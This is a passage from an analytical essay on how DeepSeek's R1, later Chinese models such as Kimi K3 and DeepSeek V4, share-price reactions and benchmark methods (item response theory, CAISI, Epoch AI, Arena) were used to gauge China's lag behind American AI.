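*Reinforcement learning* added reasoning ability. In this kind of training, a model tries many answers and the training makes the successful ones more likely. The standard method uses a second model, often about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will do. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, removed it. Their method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), generates a group of answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

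Advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model gives 16 answers to a maths problem and four are correct. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps that led to correct answers. If all 16 are wrong, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore works only if the original model sometimes succeeds.

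In February 2024, GRPO raised a small model's score on a set of competition maths problems from 46.8% to 51.7%. The same method achieved far more with V3's much stronger base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek first trained a version called R1-Zero without worked examples of reasoning, rewarding it only for correct answers and for using the right format. Its score on AIME, an American maths competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers became much longer as it began to check its work and try other approaches. R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added worked examples and further training to produce R1.

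### Who noticed, and why others did not

Specialists noticed most of these signals. A leading supercomputing conference accepted the paper on the cluster, and Alibaba's Qwen team adopted GRPO for its own maths models in September 2024. But most people outside the field saw the February paper as work on a small maths model and a way to save memory, and had no particular reason to connect it with frontier models.

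DeepSeek's competitors reacted most strongly to V2, which, according to Mok, started a price war that drew in Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent. Large companies rarely cut prices because of a rival they consider unimportant, so the price war was good evidence that V2 was useful, and outsiders could see it without understanding the technology. In the United States, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed V2 in his newsletter and expected Chinese AI models to follow Chinese electric cars and drones onto the world market. But the price cuts mattered mainly to Chinese software developers, and the American press gave them little attention.

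Technology websites reported the November preview the same day. DeepSeek let people try the model but published neither its parameters nor a paper, so outsiders had to rely largely on the company's own scores. After Wu Dao, it was reasonable to distrust such scores, but not to ignore them. Suppose a forecaster had given a 20% chance that a Chinese company would match o1-preview by the end of January, and thought such a preview was 90% likely to appear if that was going to happen and 20% likely if it was not. Seeing the preview should have raised the forecaster's estimate to about 53%.

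*How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) reports that V3 impressed Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, who called its reported training cost "a joke of a budget". But the model appeared the day after Christmas, with a long technical report. The public noticed only after DeepSeek launched its free chatbot app in January and share prices fell.

The language barrier only partly explains why observers missed these signals. DeepSeek published its technical papers in English, and anyone could read them for free. Liang's interviews, the best guide to what he was trying to do, were in Chinese. Ding had pointed out in The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019) that most Chinese researchers can read English but few Western ones can read Chinese.

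DeepSeek's obscurity probably mattered more. Analysts followed Baidu, Alibaba and a few well-funded start-ups, and had little reason to watch a hedge fund's side project. A column in The Japan Times blamed American exceptionalism and xenophobia. Prejudice may have played a part, but it can't be the whole explanation, because many of the same people had overestimated China a few years earlier.

OpenAI correctly forecast how soon a rival would catch up, but was surprised by which one did. Katrina Mulligan, who handles the company's relations with national security officials, said at a conference covered by The Washington Times (2025) that before releasing its first reasoning model, OpenAI had told officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors. DeepSeek caught up after about five months, but OpenAI had not expected the first company to do so to be Chinese. If five rivals had been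 equally likely to get there first and one was Chinese, the chance of this was 20%, so it should not have been very surprising.

### Whether R1 was predictable

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 was "an expected point on an ongoing cost reduction curve" and that the only new thing was that a Chinese company had got there first (quoted on Simon Willison's blog). According to BGR, he estimated that V3 came close to American models 7 to 10 months older, at a much lower cost, though not nearly as low as people had suggested. He later told Jordan Schneider of the newsletter ChinaTalk that the people who were shocked had missed many of the earlier steps.

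The history of the techniques supports him. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces the mixture-of-experts design back through Mixtral, a French model, to Google's work in 2020. It concludes that V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough", but adds that this is easier to see with hindsight. Costs had also been falling quickly elsewhere. Amodei noted that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the original GPT-4 and cost about a tenth as much to use.

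Amodei had a stake in the question, since he runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls. *Anthropic CEO*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, objected that he had compared V3 with a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet while counting the lag from the older one. This is a fair objection to his claim that Claude was still well ahead. But V3 had roughly matched the older version, which Anthropic released in June 2024, so a lag of at least six months still looks about right.

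The better objection is that Amodei concentrated on V3 and said little about R1-Zero. A reader who replied to *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quoted the team behind the ARC Prize, an AI reasoning competition, who thought R1-Zero was significantly more important than R1. OpenAI had kept o1's training method secret, but R1-Zero showed publicly that rewarding correct answers could produce long, careful reasoning without human examples to copy. Nobody could have predicted that from a trend in costs, although OpenAI and perhaps other companies already knew something similar.

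R1 also became easier to predict over the course of 2024. Early that year, a careful observer could have expected some Chinese company to come within a year of the frontier, but would have had little reason to pick DeepSeek. The release of V2 in May made DeepSeek a plausible candidate. After the November preview, the main uncertainty was whether the finished model would match the preview's scores.

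Gordon writes that few long-term observers of China's economy were surprised. That is hard to check unless they wrote down their forecasts beforehand, and some of the best-informed observers admitted they were wrong. "A lot of us, including myself, got this wrong," Ding told him. Ding thought the gap had visibly begun to close in autumn 2024, especially among open models.

### What later work showed about hardware and methods

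In September 2025, Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. In its supplement, DeepSeek disclosed that it had used A100 chips for early experiments and 512 H800s to train R1. The additional training took about 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed. If these figures are right, adding reasoning to a good model took little compute, and chip limits were less of an obstacle to that step than to training the base model.

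It is unclear how many chips DeepSeek had in all. Mok cites experts who thought the research before the final training run must have required many more chips than the run itself, and an unnamed source who told Wired that DeepSeek had probably used about 50,000. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of banned H100 chips and had tried to get more through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. Neither side published enough evidence for outsiders to tell which account was right.

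The training method held up better when others tested it. Within days of R1's release, Berkeley researchers used the same approach to teach a very small model to solve number puzzles. But Zichen Liu and colleagues found later in 2025 that V3's base model sometimes corrected itself before any reinforcement learning. The likely reason, according to the R1 paper, is that the base model had already seen much mathematical and programming text containing worked reasoning. Some web pages in its training data also contained answers from OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have strengthened abilities that V3 already partly had. Anyone could have downloaded V3 and tested it for these abilities almost four weeks before R1 appeared.

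## How stock markets priced DeepSeek and Kimi K3

On Monday 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%. The company lost $589 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Nvidia's share price depends on how many chips it will sell and at what profit. Chinese AI ability is only one of the things that affect this, so the fall is not a direct measure of how far Chinese AI had come.

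The losses were heavy but limited to part of the market. According to Lincoln Daily News' *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 1/27/2025* (2025), the S&P 500 fell 1.5% and the Nasdaq Composite 3.1%, while the Dow Jones Industrial Average rose 0.7%. Electricity companies that hoped to supply AI data centres also fell sharply. The S&P 500 gives large companies more weight, so declines in a few of them can lower the whole index. *Stock Market Update*, a daily summary from Briefing.com, reported that a version giving every company equal weight rose 0.1%.

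Nvidia rose 8.8% to $128.86 the next day (*Stock Market Update*, 2025), regaining about 43% of Monday's loss. The S&P 500 regained more than half of its loss (ClickOrlando, 2025). Nvidia's shares did not close above their 24 January price until June, but by then they had also fallen and recovered with news about American tariffs.

### Why the fall came a month late

DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost in late December, and R1 on 20 January. If share prices already reflected all public information, neither release should have moved Nvidia's share price on 27 January. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) had been writing about DeepSeek for months, and pointed out in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for investors, that the company was not really news to people who followed the industry closely.

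*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) examines share prices around 29 releases of AI models. Because the market reacted late to R1, the paper gives it two dates, one for the release and one a week later for "market recognition". Across all the releases, the shares most sensitive to AI did better on average than the least sensitive, so the fall in January 2025 was unusual in its direction as well as its timing.

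Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, found that American Google searches for DeepSeek jumped on the day of R1's release and peaked on 28 January. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart on Sunday 26 January, the day before share prices fell.

Investors also had new information by the time they reacted. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, notes that prices moved only after outsiders had analysed the model and early figures showed that people were using it. Waiting was reasonable, because most of the first test scores came from DeepSeek itself. But an app's popularity doesn't show what its model cost to train, and the low training cost was what threatened Nvidia. That cost had been public since December, so much of the delay was probably due to inattention.

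### What the $5.6 million covered

The cost came from a short calculation in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. DeepSeek counted the hours that its chips had spent on each stage of training, then multiplied the total by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

(2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000) hours × $2 = $5.576 million

The three numbers cover V3's main training, its training to handle longer texts, and its final adjustments. The reinforcement learning that produced R1 cost about another $294,000, according to a later account that Taboga cites.

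The number of chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for training V3 was believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for training costs to estimate that a model like V3 would need about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its cost estimate was only $2.9 million, lower than DeepSeek's, mainly because it assumed cheaper computing.

But the figure covered only the final, successful training run. DeepSeek stated in the same paragraph that it had left out earlier research and *ablation experiments*, in which engineers remove or change one part of a system to see its effect. The figure also omitted staff, data and the purchase of the chips. DatacenterDynamics pointed out that DeepSeek had not rented the machines.

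Many people dropped these qualifications. The Christian Science Monitor's *China's DeepSeek impresses. But is a 'fast follow' good enough in AI?* contrasted "the West's billions" with a Chinese model developed for $5.6 million, comparing the cost of one training run with the cost of building an industry. Bank of America called DeepSeek's claim "misleading" within days, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, but DeepSeek had disclosed what it left out. Readers of the 1957 missile estimate made a similar mistake when they overlooked the agencies' statement that the figure of 500 was arbitrary.

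Others tried to estimate the company's total spending:

- Amodei of Anthropic took a reported figure of 50,000 Nvidia chips and put their cost at about $1 billion, in an essay quoted by AI for Less Suffering. That is about $20,000 a chip.
- Patel and colleagues also started from about 50,000 chips, but counted the servers around them and arrived at about $1.6 billion.
- Unnamed experts told Reuters that the chips for DeepSeek's earlier research could have cost more than $1 billion, Mok reports, but they gave no calculation.

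These estimates agree fairly well, but that is weak evidence that they are right, because at least two depend on the same chip count, which DeepSeek had not confirmed. If the true count was 25,000, both estimates would be about double the correct figure.

The $1 billion figure overstates the cost of V3, because a company can use its chips for years to develop other models and serve customers. At Amodei's price, the 2,048 chips that trained V3 would have cost about $41 million to buy, but the training used them for only about eight weeks. Rental cost is a sensible measure of a single run if it is compared with the cost of other single runs.

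On that basis, DeepSeek's cost advantage was real but much smaller than the headlines suggested. Willison quotes Amodei's disclosure that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, which suggests perhaps five times V3's cost. Taboga cites an outside estimate of $170 million for Llama 3.1, a large model that Meta released in July 2024, which is about 30 times V3's cost. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with $1 billion would have given a ratio of about 180.

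### What investors may have believed

Investors could have sold Nvidia because they thought Chinese companies had become better at AI, because they expected everyone to need fewer chips, or because they expected AI to become less profitable. These beliefs have different implications for other companies, so looking at which other stocks rose and fell helps to distinguish between the beliefs.

A drop in expected chip demand fits the share price moves best. Cheaper AI is bad for companies that sell chips but may help those that buy them. The main index of American chip shares fell 9.1%, while Alphabet fell 4.2%, Amazon rose 0.2% and Meta rose 1.9%. If investors had simply decided that China was catching up, American companies that competed with DeepSeek, such as these three, should have fallen most.

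Zhao tested this with an *event study*, which estimates how each share would have moved given the rest of the market, subtracts that from its actual move, and adds up the differences over several days. American companies that had often discussed generative AI with investors gained 1.2% compared with those that had rarely done so. For the 733 companies in the first group, this came to about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6%. Investors apparently thought DeepSeek had shifted some of the profits from AI developers and their suppliers to the companies that use AI.

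All these companies experienced the same event in the same week, so other news that helped them could have produced the same result. Zhao checked whether tariffs were one such cause by grouping companies by how often they mentioned tariffs, and found no effect. The gains also lasted through the following month, so a brief burst of enthusiasm is less likely to explain them.

The belief about profits is harder to test. In *The 8 things most people missed about DeepSeek*, Marcus (2025) argued that price wars threatened OpenAI and Anthropic more than they threatened Nvidia. He had good reason to expect pressure on prices, since R1 cost $2.19 per million output tokens and OpenAI's o1-preview cost $60. But neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was publicly traded at the time, so investors had no direct way to sell their shares. That may be part of the reason Nvidia's stock fell furthest.

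### Whether cheaper AI reduces demand for chips

Many people answered the fear about chips with the *Jevons paradox*, the idea that when a resource does more work for the same money, people may find so many new uses for it that they spend more on it in total. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal.

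Whether this happens depends on how strongly demand responds to price. Suppose the cost of a given amount of AI work falls by a factor of k, and people respond by using k^e times as much. Total spending then changes by a factor of:

k^e / k = k^(e − 1)

If the cost of AI falls tenfold and the price elasticity of demand (e) is 1.3, people use about 20 times as much AI and spend twice as much on it. If e is 0.7, they use five times as much and spend half as much. The Jevons paradox therefore holds only if e is greater than 1, and nobody could be sure in January 2025 that it was.

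Since then spending has grown quickly. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion between April 2025 and April 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers use many companies' models, weekly use grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The four leading American laboratories' share fell from 64% to 23%, but use of their models still grew almost fortyfold. By July 2026 the largest cloud companies were spending about $700 billion, according to The Next Web, mostly in the hope of later profits.

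Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice. The figures show that the feared collapse in demand for chips did not happen in the following eighteen months, but they don't show that lower prices caused the growth in spending. Spending might have grown even faster without DeepSeek, and models that reason at length need more computing for each answer, whatever computing costs.

Investors were also not necessarily foolish to sell. A fall of 17% is consistent with investors thinking that chip demand would probably hold up, but that a very bad outcome had become more likely.

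### The reaction to Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and shares fell again. The table uses the price changes that Taboga collected. The first column covers one day of trading and the second covers two.

| | DeepSeek R1 (24–27 January 2025) | Kimi K3 (15–17 July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| American chip index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
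| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not yet listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | Not yet listed | −35.1% |

The wider indices fell by almost the same amount after DeepSeek and Kimi K3, but this is partly a coincidence. The Nasdaq Composite lost 1.5% on Thursday 16 July (AsiaOne, *Slumping AI stocks drag down markets around the world*, 2026) and another 1.4% on Friday (The Motley Fool, *Stock Market Today, July 17*, 2026). Press reports linked K3 mainly to Friday's losses.

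Chip shares had also been falling for weeks. South Korea's main index, which two memory-chip makers dominate, lost 10% on 23 June, according to Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls 579 Points on Global AI Bubble Fear*. Choe (2026), in *Swings for AI stocks whipsaw markets worldwide, while oil prices keep climbing*, wrote that K3 "further shook markets" but also listed other reasons for selling on 17 July, including the war with Iran, rising oil prices and poor results from some companies. Taboga did not try to separate K3's effect from the others, and no event study has yet done so.

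The largest losses were in China, at Zhipu and MiniMax, which both sell their own AI models. Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model until K3 appeared. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops models but has many other businesses, hardly moved. Taboga concludes that investors saw K3 as another strong competitor at existing prices rather than a cheaper way to make AI. Earlier enthusiasm may also help explain the size of Zhipu's fall. The Standard reported that Zhipu's shares had jumped by as much as 40% in June, in an article linked from its *Moonshots Kimi K3 debut seen as AIs next DeepSeek Moment*.

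K3's prices support Taboga's conclusion. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, nearly seven times R1's price. That was less than a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but K3 used many tokens to reach an answer. Running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a saving of 29%. A technology specialist nevertheless said in DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that Chinese companies were pricing comparable models at a tenth of American rates, which had been true of R1 but not of K3.

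Some investors even expected K3 to increase demand for chips, at least in China. Shares in SMIC, the country's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 5.4% on the following Monday, according to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026). Within days, Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it could not serve everyone who wanted to use the model.

### What a share price can reveal about a rival

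Share prices have some advantages over expert opinion. Investors lose money when they are wrong, and they have a reason to act quickly on what they learn. But a price change combines how much investors changed their minds with how much they think is at stake. In the simplest case:

Fall in price = rise in the probability of a bad outcome × share of value lost if it happens

If weak demand for chips would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% fall means investors raised the probability of weak demand by 34 percentage points. If it would cut Nvidia's value by 85%, they raised that probability by only 20 points. The price alone cannot show which is right, and neither number is the probability that China will catch up.

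Share prices also respond to surprises, which need not be about ability. *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that many observers, including Amodei, had not expected a Chinese model to come as close to the best American ones as K3 did for another six months. Amodei had described DeepSeek's V3 as roughly what the trend in costs predicted. If Nvidia's share price reflected surprise about Chinese ability, it should have fallen more after K3 than after DeepSeek. It fell about a quarter as much, perhaps because investors had seen Nvidia's sales keep growing after DeepSeek.

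A share price is better evidence when the company's profits depend closely on what is being measured. Zhipu's 35% fall is fairly good evidence that investors thought K3 had displaced its best model, but it reflects the ranking of Chinese companies and gives little evidence of the gap between them and American ones. The share prices of OpenAI and Anthropic would have been the obvious measure of that gap, but both companies were still private in July 2026. Futures linked to their expected share prices fell by 5.0% and 1.8%, respectively, but these traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers and sellers may have had a large effect on the price.

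## How the choice of test changes the measured gap

Testing a rival's technology measures its progress more directly than share prices do, and outsiders can test nearly all leading Chinese AI models because they are open-weight. But in spring 2026, test results led to opposite headlines. On 16 April, Fortune (2026) reported that China had nearly closed its gap with the United States in AI performance, based on a Stanford University comparison of chatbot ratings. A few weeks later, The Decoder covered CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 under the headline *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

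Estimates of the gap also varied widely for a single model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, and people who compared it with American models put it about two to eight months behind. Suppose a forecaster had given a 70% chance that V4 would be less than six months behind. Their squared error would be 0.09 if the gap was two months and 0.49 if it was eight, so scoring the forecast requires choosing a test first.

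### Backward-looking and forward-looking lag

The backward-looking and forward-looking lags, the two possible meanings of Eric Schmidt's "two or three years", differ when the leader and the rival improve at different speeds. In this example, the leader gains one point a month and the rival gains three quarters of a point:

| | Leader's score | Rival's score |
|---|---|---|
| Six months ago | **94** | 89.5 |
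| Today | 100 | **94** |
| In eight months | 108 | 100 |

The rival scores 94 today, and the leader scored 94 six months ago, so the backward-looking lag is six months. The rival will reach the leader's current 100 in eight months, which is the forward-looking lag. On a chart with time running from left to right, the first is the distance left from the rival's current position to the leader's line. The second is the distance right from the leader's current position to the rival's line. At steady speeds:

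Backward-looking lag = gap in points / leader's speed = 6 / 1 = 6 months

Forward-looking lag = gap in points / rival's speed = 6 / 0.75 = 8 months

If the rival gained 1.5 points a month instead, it would reach 100 in four months, although the backward-looking lag would still be six months.

The backward-looking lag is measurable today, but the forward-looking lag is a forecast. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, published in July 2026, the blogger scaling01 (2026) put the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, about five months behind, looking backwards. On the same scale, the trend suggested that Chinese models would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, from April 2026, until March 2027, a forward-looking lag of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. Someone who wants to know how long an American advantage will last needs the forward-looking lag, but news reports usually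 give the backward-looking one.

Once the rival catches up, the forward-looking and backward-looking lags cover the same period. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched several of its scores in January 2025. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the WeirdML benchmark, puts this gap at 4.3 months, which was the forward-looking lag in September and the backward-looking lag in January.

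The WeirdML team dates each gap by when the rival closes it. If they dated each gap by when it opened, their figures for recent months could include only gaps that had already closed. Those would be the short ones, so rivals would always seem to be catching up faster.

### Item response theory

CAISI estimated V4's lag with a version of *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates test-takers' ability and the difficulty of questions together. Researchers developed it for human exams. CAISI treats each AI model as a student and each benchmark task as a question, and uses this formula:

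p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the chance that the model solves the task, θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, and the chance rises towards 100% as ability increases.

The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. Under this formula, the odds are e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. This lets testers compare models that have not all taken the same tests, as long as the tests overlap enough.

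CAISI reports ability on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out a day before V4, scored 1,260, and V4 scored 800. The ratio of their odds is therefore:

3^((1,260 − 800) / 200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5

On a task that V4 has a 50% chance of solving, GPT-5.5's odds are 12.5 times as high, which gives it a chance of about 93%. At the same odds ratio, GPT-5.5's chance is about 58% on a task where V4's is 10%, and about 99% where V4's is 90%. The same difference in ability can therefore appear as a gap of 48 percentage points on a hard test or 9 on an easy one. Both models scored 96% on a 2024 mathematics competition, so that test showed no gap between them.

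CAISI then plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and fitted a trend line for each country. V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, in August 2025. Since then the best American score had risen by about 460 points, or nearly 60 a month. The margin of error on V4's score was 28 points, or about half a month of progress at that rate. That margin covers chance variation in the results, but not the possibility that other tests would have produced a different result.

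The formula also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability, which doesn't fit V4 well. V4 did slightly better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in mathematics but much worse in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so its overall score depends on how much weight each subject gets.

### DeepSeek V4 on public and held-out tests

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, estimated that V4 was "approximately 3 to 6 months" behind the frontier on standard reasoning benchmarks. On these, V4 did better than GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro, which were four to five months old, and slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were about two months old.

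DeepSeek's results for *agents*, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, suggested a longer lag. In its internal tests, V4 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was almost seven months old, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. Commentators mostly repeated the figure for reasoning as if it covered everything. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* did this too, though it also called the figure broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* said the model felt further behind than DeepSeek admitted.

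Other people read public results as even more favourable to V4. CAISI read DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both about two months old. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb compared models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a popular average of about ten benchmarks. On that index, V4 matched Claude Sonnet 4.6 and was 2.2 months behind.

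CAISI found a longer lag partly because it used two *held-out tests*, whose tasks are not public. One was PortBench, its own test of whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. The other was a "semi-private" set of puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved in CAISI's evaluation.

| Benchmark | Held out | DeepSeek V4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
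|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (maths) | No | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | No | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | No | 96 | 94 | 99 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| FrontierScience (science) | No | 74 | 72 | 79 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | No | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | Yes | 46 | 63 | 79 |
| PortBench (software) | Yes | 44 | 60 | 78 |
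| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | No | 32 | 46 | 71 |

On the first six benchmarks, V4 averaged 88% and Opus 4.6 averaged 87%. Opus 4.6 was less than three months old, so a tester who used only these six could have reported a lag of under three months. But the similar averages are weak evidence of equal ability, because both models scored at least 90% on four of the six. On the last three benchmarks, V4 averaged 41% and Opus 4.6 averaged 56%.

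A public test can overstate a model's ability in two ways. The questions and answers may end up in its training data, so it remembers answers instead of working them out. Developers may also train it on many tasks that closely resemble the test. Suppose a model can solve 44% of a test's tasks without having seen the answers, and has memorised answers to a quarter of the rest. It will score 44 + 14 = 58%, almost as high as Opus 4.6's score on PortBench. Held-out tests prevent memorisation if the tasks stay secret, but they only partly prevent training on similar tasks, because developers can still guess what kinds of task will appear.

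Other models show the same pattern as V4. *How far behind are open models* measures the lag on 17 benchmarks as the number of months between the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores. The lag was about 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 on private ones. The WeirdML team got nearly the same recent results when they counted only Chinese open-weight models.

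DeepSeek's estimate and CAISI's also differ because they cover different skills. DeepSeek hadn't reported results on any of the three tests where V4 was furthest behind. Held-out tests don't explain the whole difference, because V4 also did badly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a university's cybersecurity training site and did not count as held out. There was no sign that DeepSeek had invented its scores, and CAISI got the same result when it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond test.

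### Whether to trust a government's test of its rival

One objection to CAISI's estimate is that outsiders could not check PortBench, because CAISI had published neither the tasks nor a detailed description. It promised to describe the test later. Secrecy makes cheating harder, but it also makes the test harder to criticise, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed.

CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which administers the controls on chip exports to China. Readers have reason to be wary when a government grades its rival, but it isn't clear which result the department would prefer, because a long Chinese lag suggests that the controls are working and a short one is an argument for tightening them.

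CAISI says it committed to its set of benchmarks before seeing the results. It also ran V4 with DeepSeek's recommended settings. Committing in advance rules out the simplest kind of bias, where a tester tries twenty benchmarks and reports the worst five. But a tester who already knows a rival's weak points can still choose tests in advance that expose them.

CAISI knew something about the weak points of Chinese models from earlier testing. When it tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, the model nearly matched GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test, scoring 89.3% to GPT-5's 89.8%, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI didn't use that knowledge test for V4. It had good reason to drop the test, since all good models score about 90% on it and it barely distinguishes between them, but doing so removed a subject in which Chinese models did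 well.

The measured gap also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, but it tested V4 on only one benchmark in abstract reasoning and one in cybersecurity, where it estimated the result from a subset of the tasks. If the weights applied only to the nine benchmarks in the table, the three on which V4 did worst made up half of its overall score. Giving every benchmark the same weight would have reduced their share to a third, and neither weighting is obviously wrong.

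Held-out tests may also favour American models. To test a closed model, outsiders usually have to send the questions to the company's servers, whereas they can run an open-weight model on machines they control. *How far behind are open models* warns that the private tests may overstate the lag for this reason. It adds that some testers rent open-weight models from other companies, where a faulty setup can lower the scores. CAISI avoided the second problem by running V4 itself.

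People outside government got results similar to CAISI's, which is the best reason to take its estimate seriously. The WeirdML team's range of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks includes that estimate, and so does one reading of the scores from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

### Epoch AI's seven-month average

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, also using item response theory. scaling01 explains that it estimates two numbers for each benchmark, so the formula becomes:

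Expected score = σ(a × (θ − δ))

The difficulty δ is the ability at which a model would score 50%. The slope a measures how sharply scores rise with ability. A benchmark with a steep slope separates models near its difficulty well, and its results affect the estimates more. This reduces the need to choose weights by hand, although someone still has to choose the benchmarks. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024 scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

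Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models were an average of seven months behind American ones, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. For each day, its researchers took the best Chinese model's score and calculated how long ago an American model had first beaten it, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The 14 months ran from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

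A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears, and then it falls. The average over all days is therefore usually longer than the average over release days. CAISI's figure of eight months applied to a new release, so it isn't the same kind of figure as Epoch AI's seven months, even though the two are close.

The rule for deciding when two models are equal also has a large effect on the measured gap. In scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, V4 has 149.2 points. GPT-5 reached 150.0 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5 Pro reached 150.3 on 7 October, and Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.1 on 18 November. If any higher score counts as better, V4 was eight and a half months behind the American models at release. With a one-point tolerance, GPT-5 counts as equal to V4 but GPT-5 Pro does not, so the lag is six and a half months. With a tolerance of 1.1 points, GPT-5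 Pro also counts as equal, and the lag falls to about five months.

The choice of test can also change which model counts as the rival's best. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But on Epoch AI's scale, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4, scored 151.0, which is higher than V4 but within the margin of error. With a one-point tolerance, K2.6's score puts China about five months behind in late April.

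In a study of open-weight models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI reported how far they lagged behind closed models under two tests. The first counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of many random resamples of the benchmark results. By this test, open-weight models were four months behind on average. The second required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, and the lag was six months.

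The 5% rule gives the trailing model the benefit of the doubt, so less precise measurements tend to give a shorter lag, because they make it harder to rule out that the models are equal. An analyst who added more tests and got more precise scores might report a longer lag even if neither side had changed.

### Why Stanford's 2.7% gap misleads

Fortune based its report that China had nearly closed the gap on the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. According to the survey, the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% in March 2026.

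Stanford's 2.7% figure comes from Arena, a website where users see two anonymous answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Arena rates models roughly the way chess federations rate players. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points, and Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview, the best Chinese model, had 1,464. Stanford divided the 39-point difference by 1,464.

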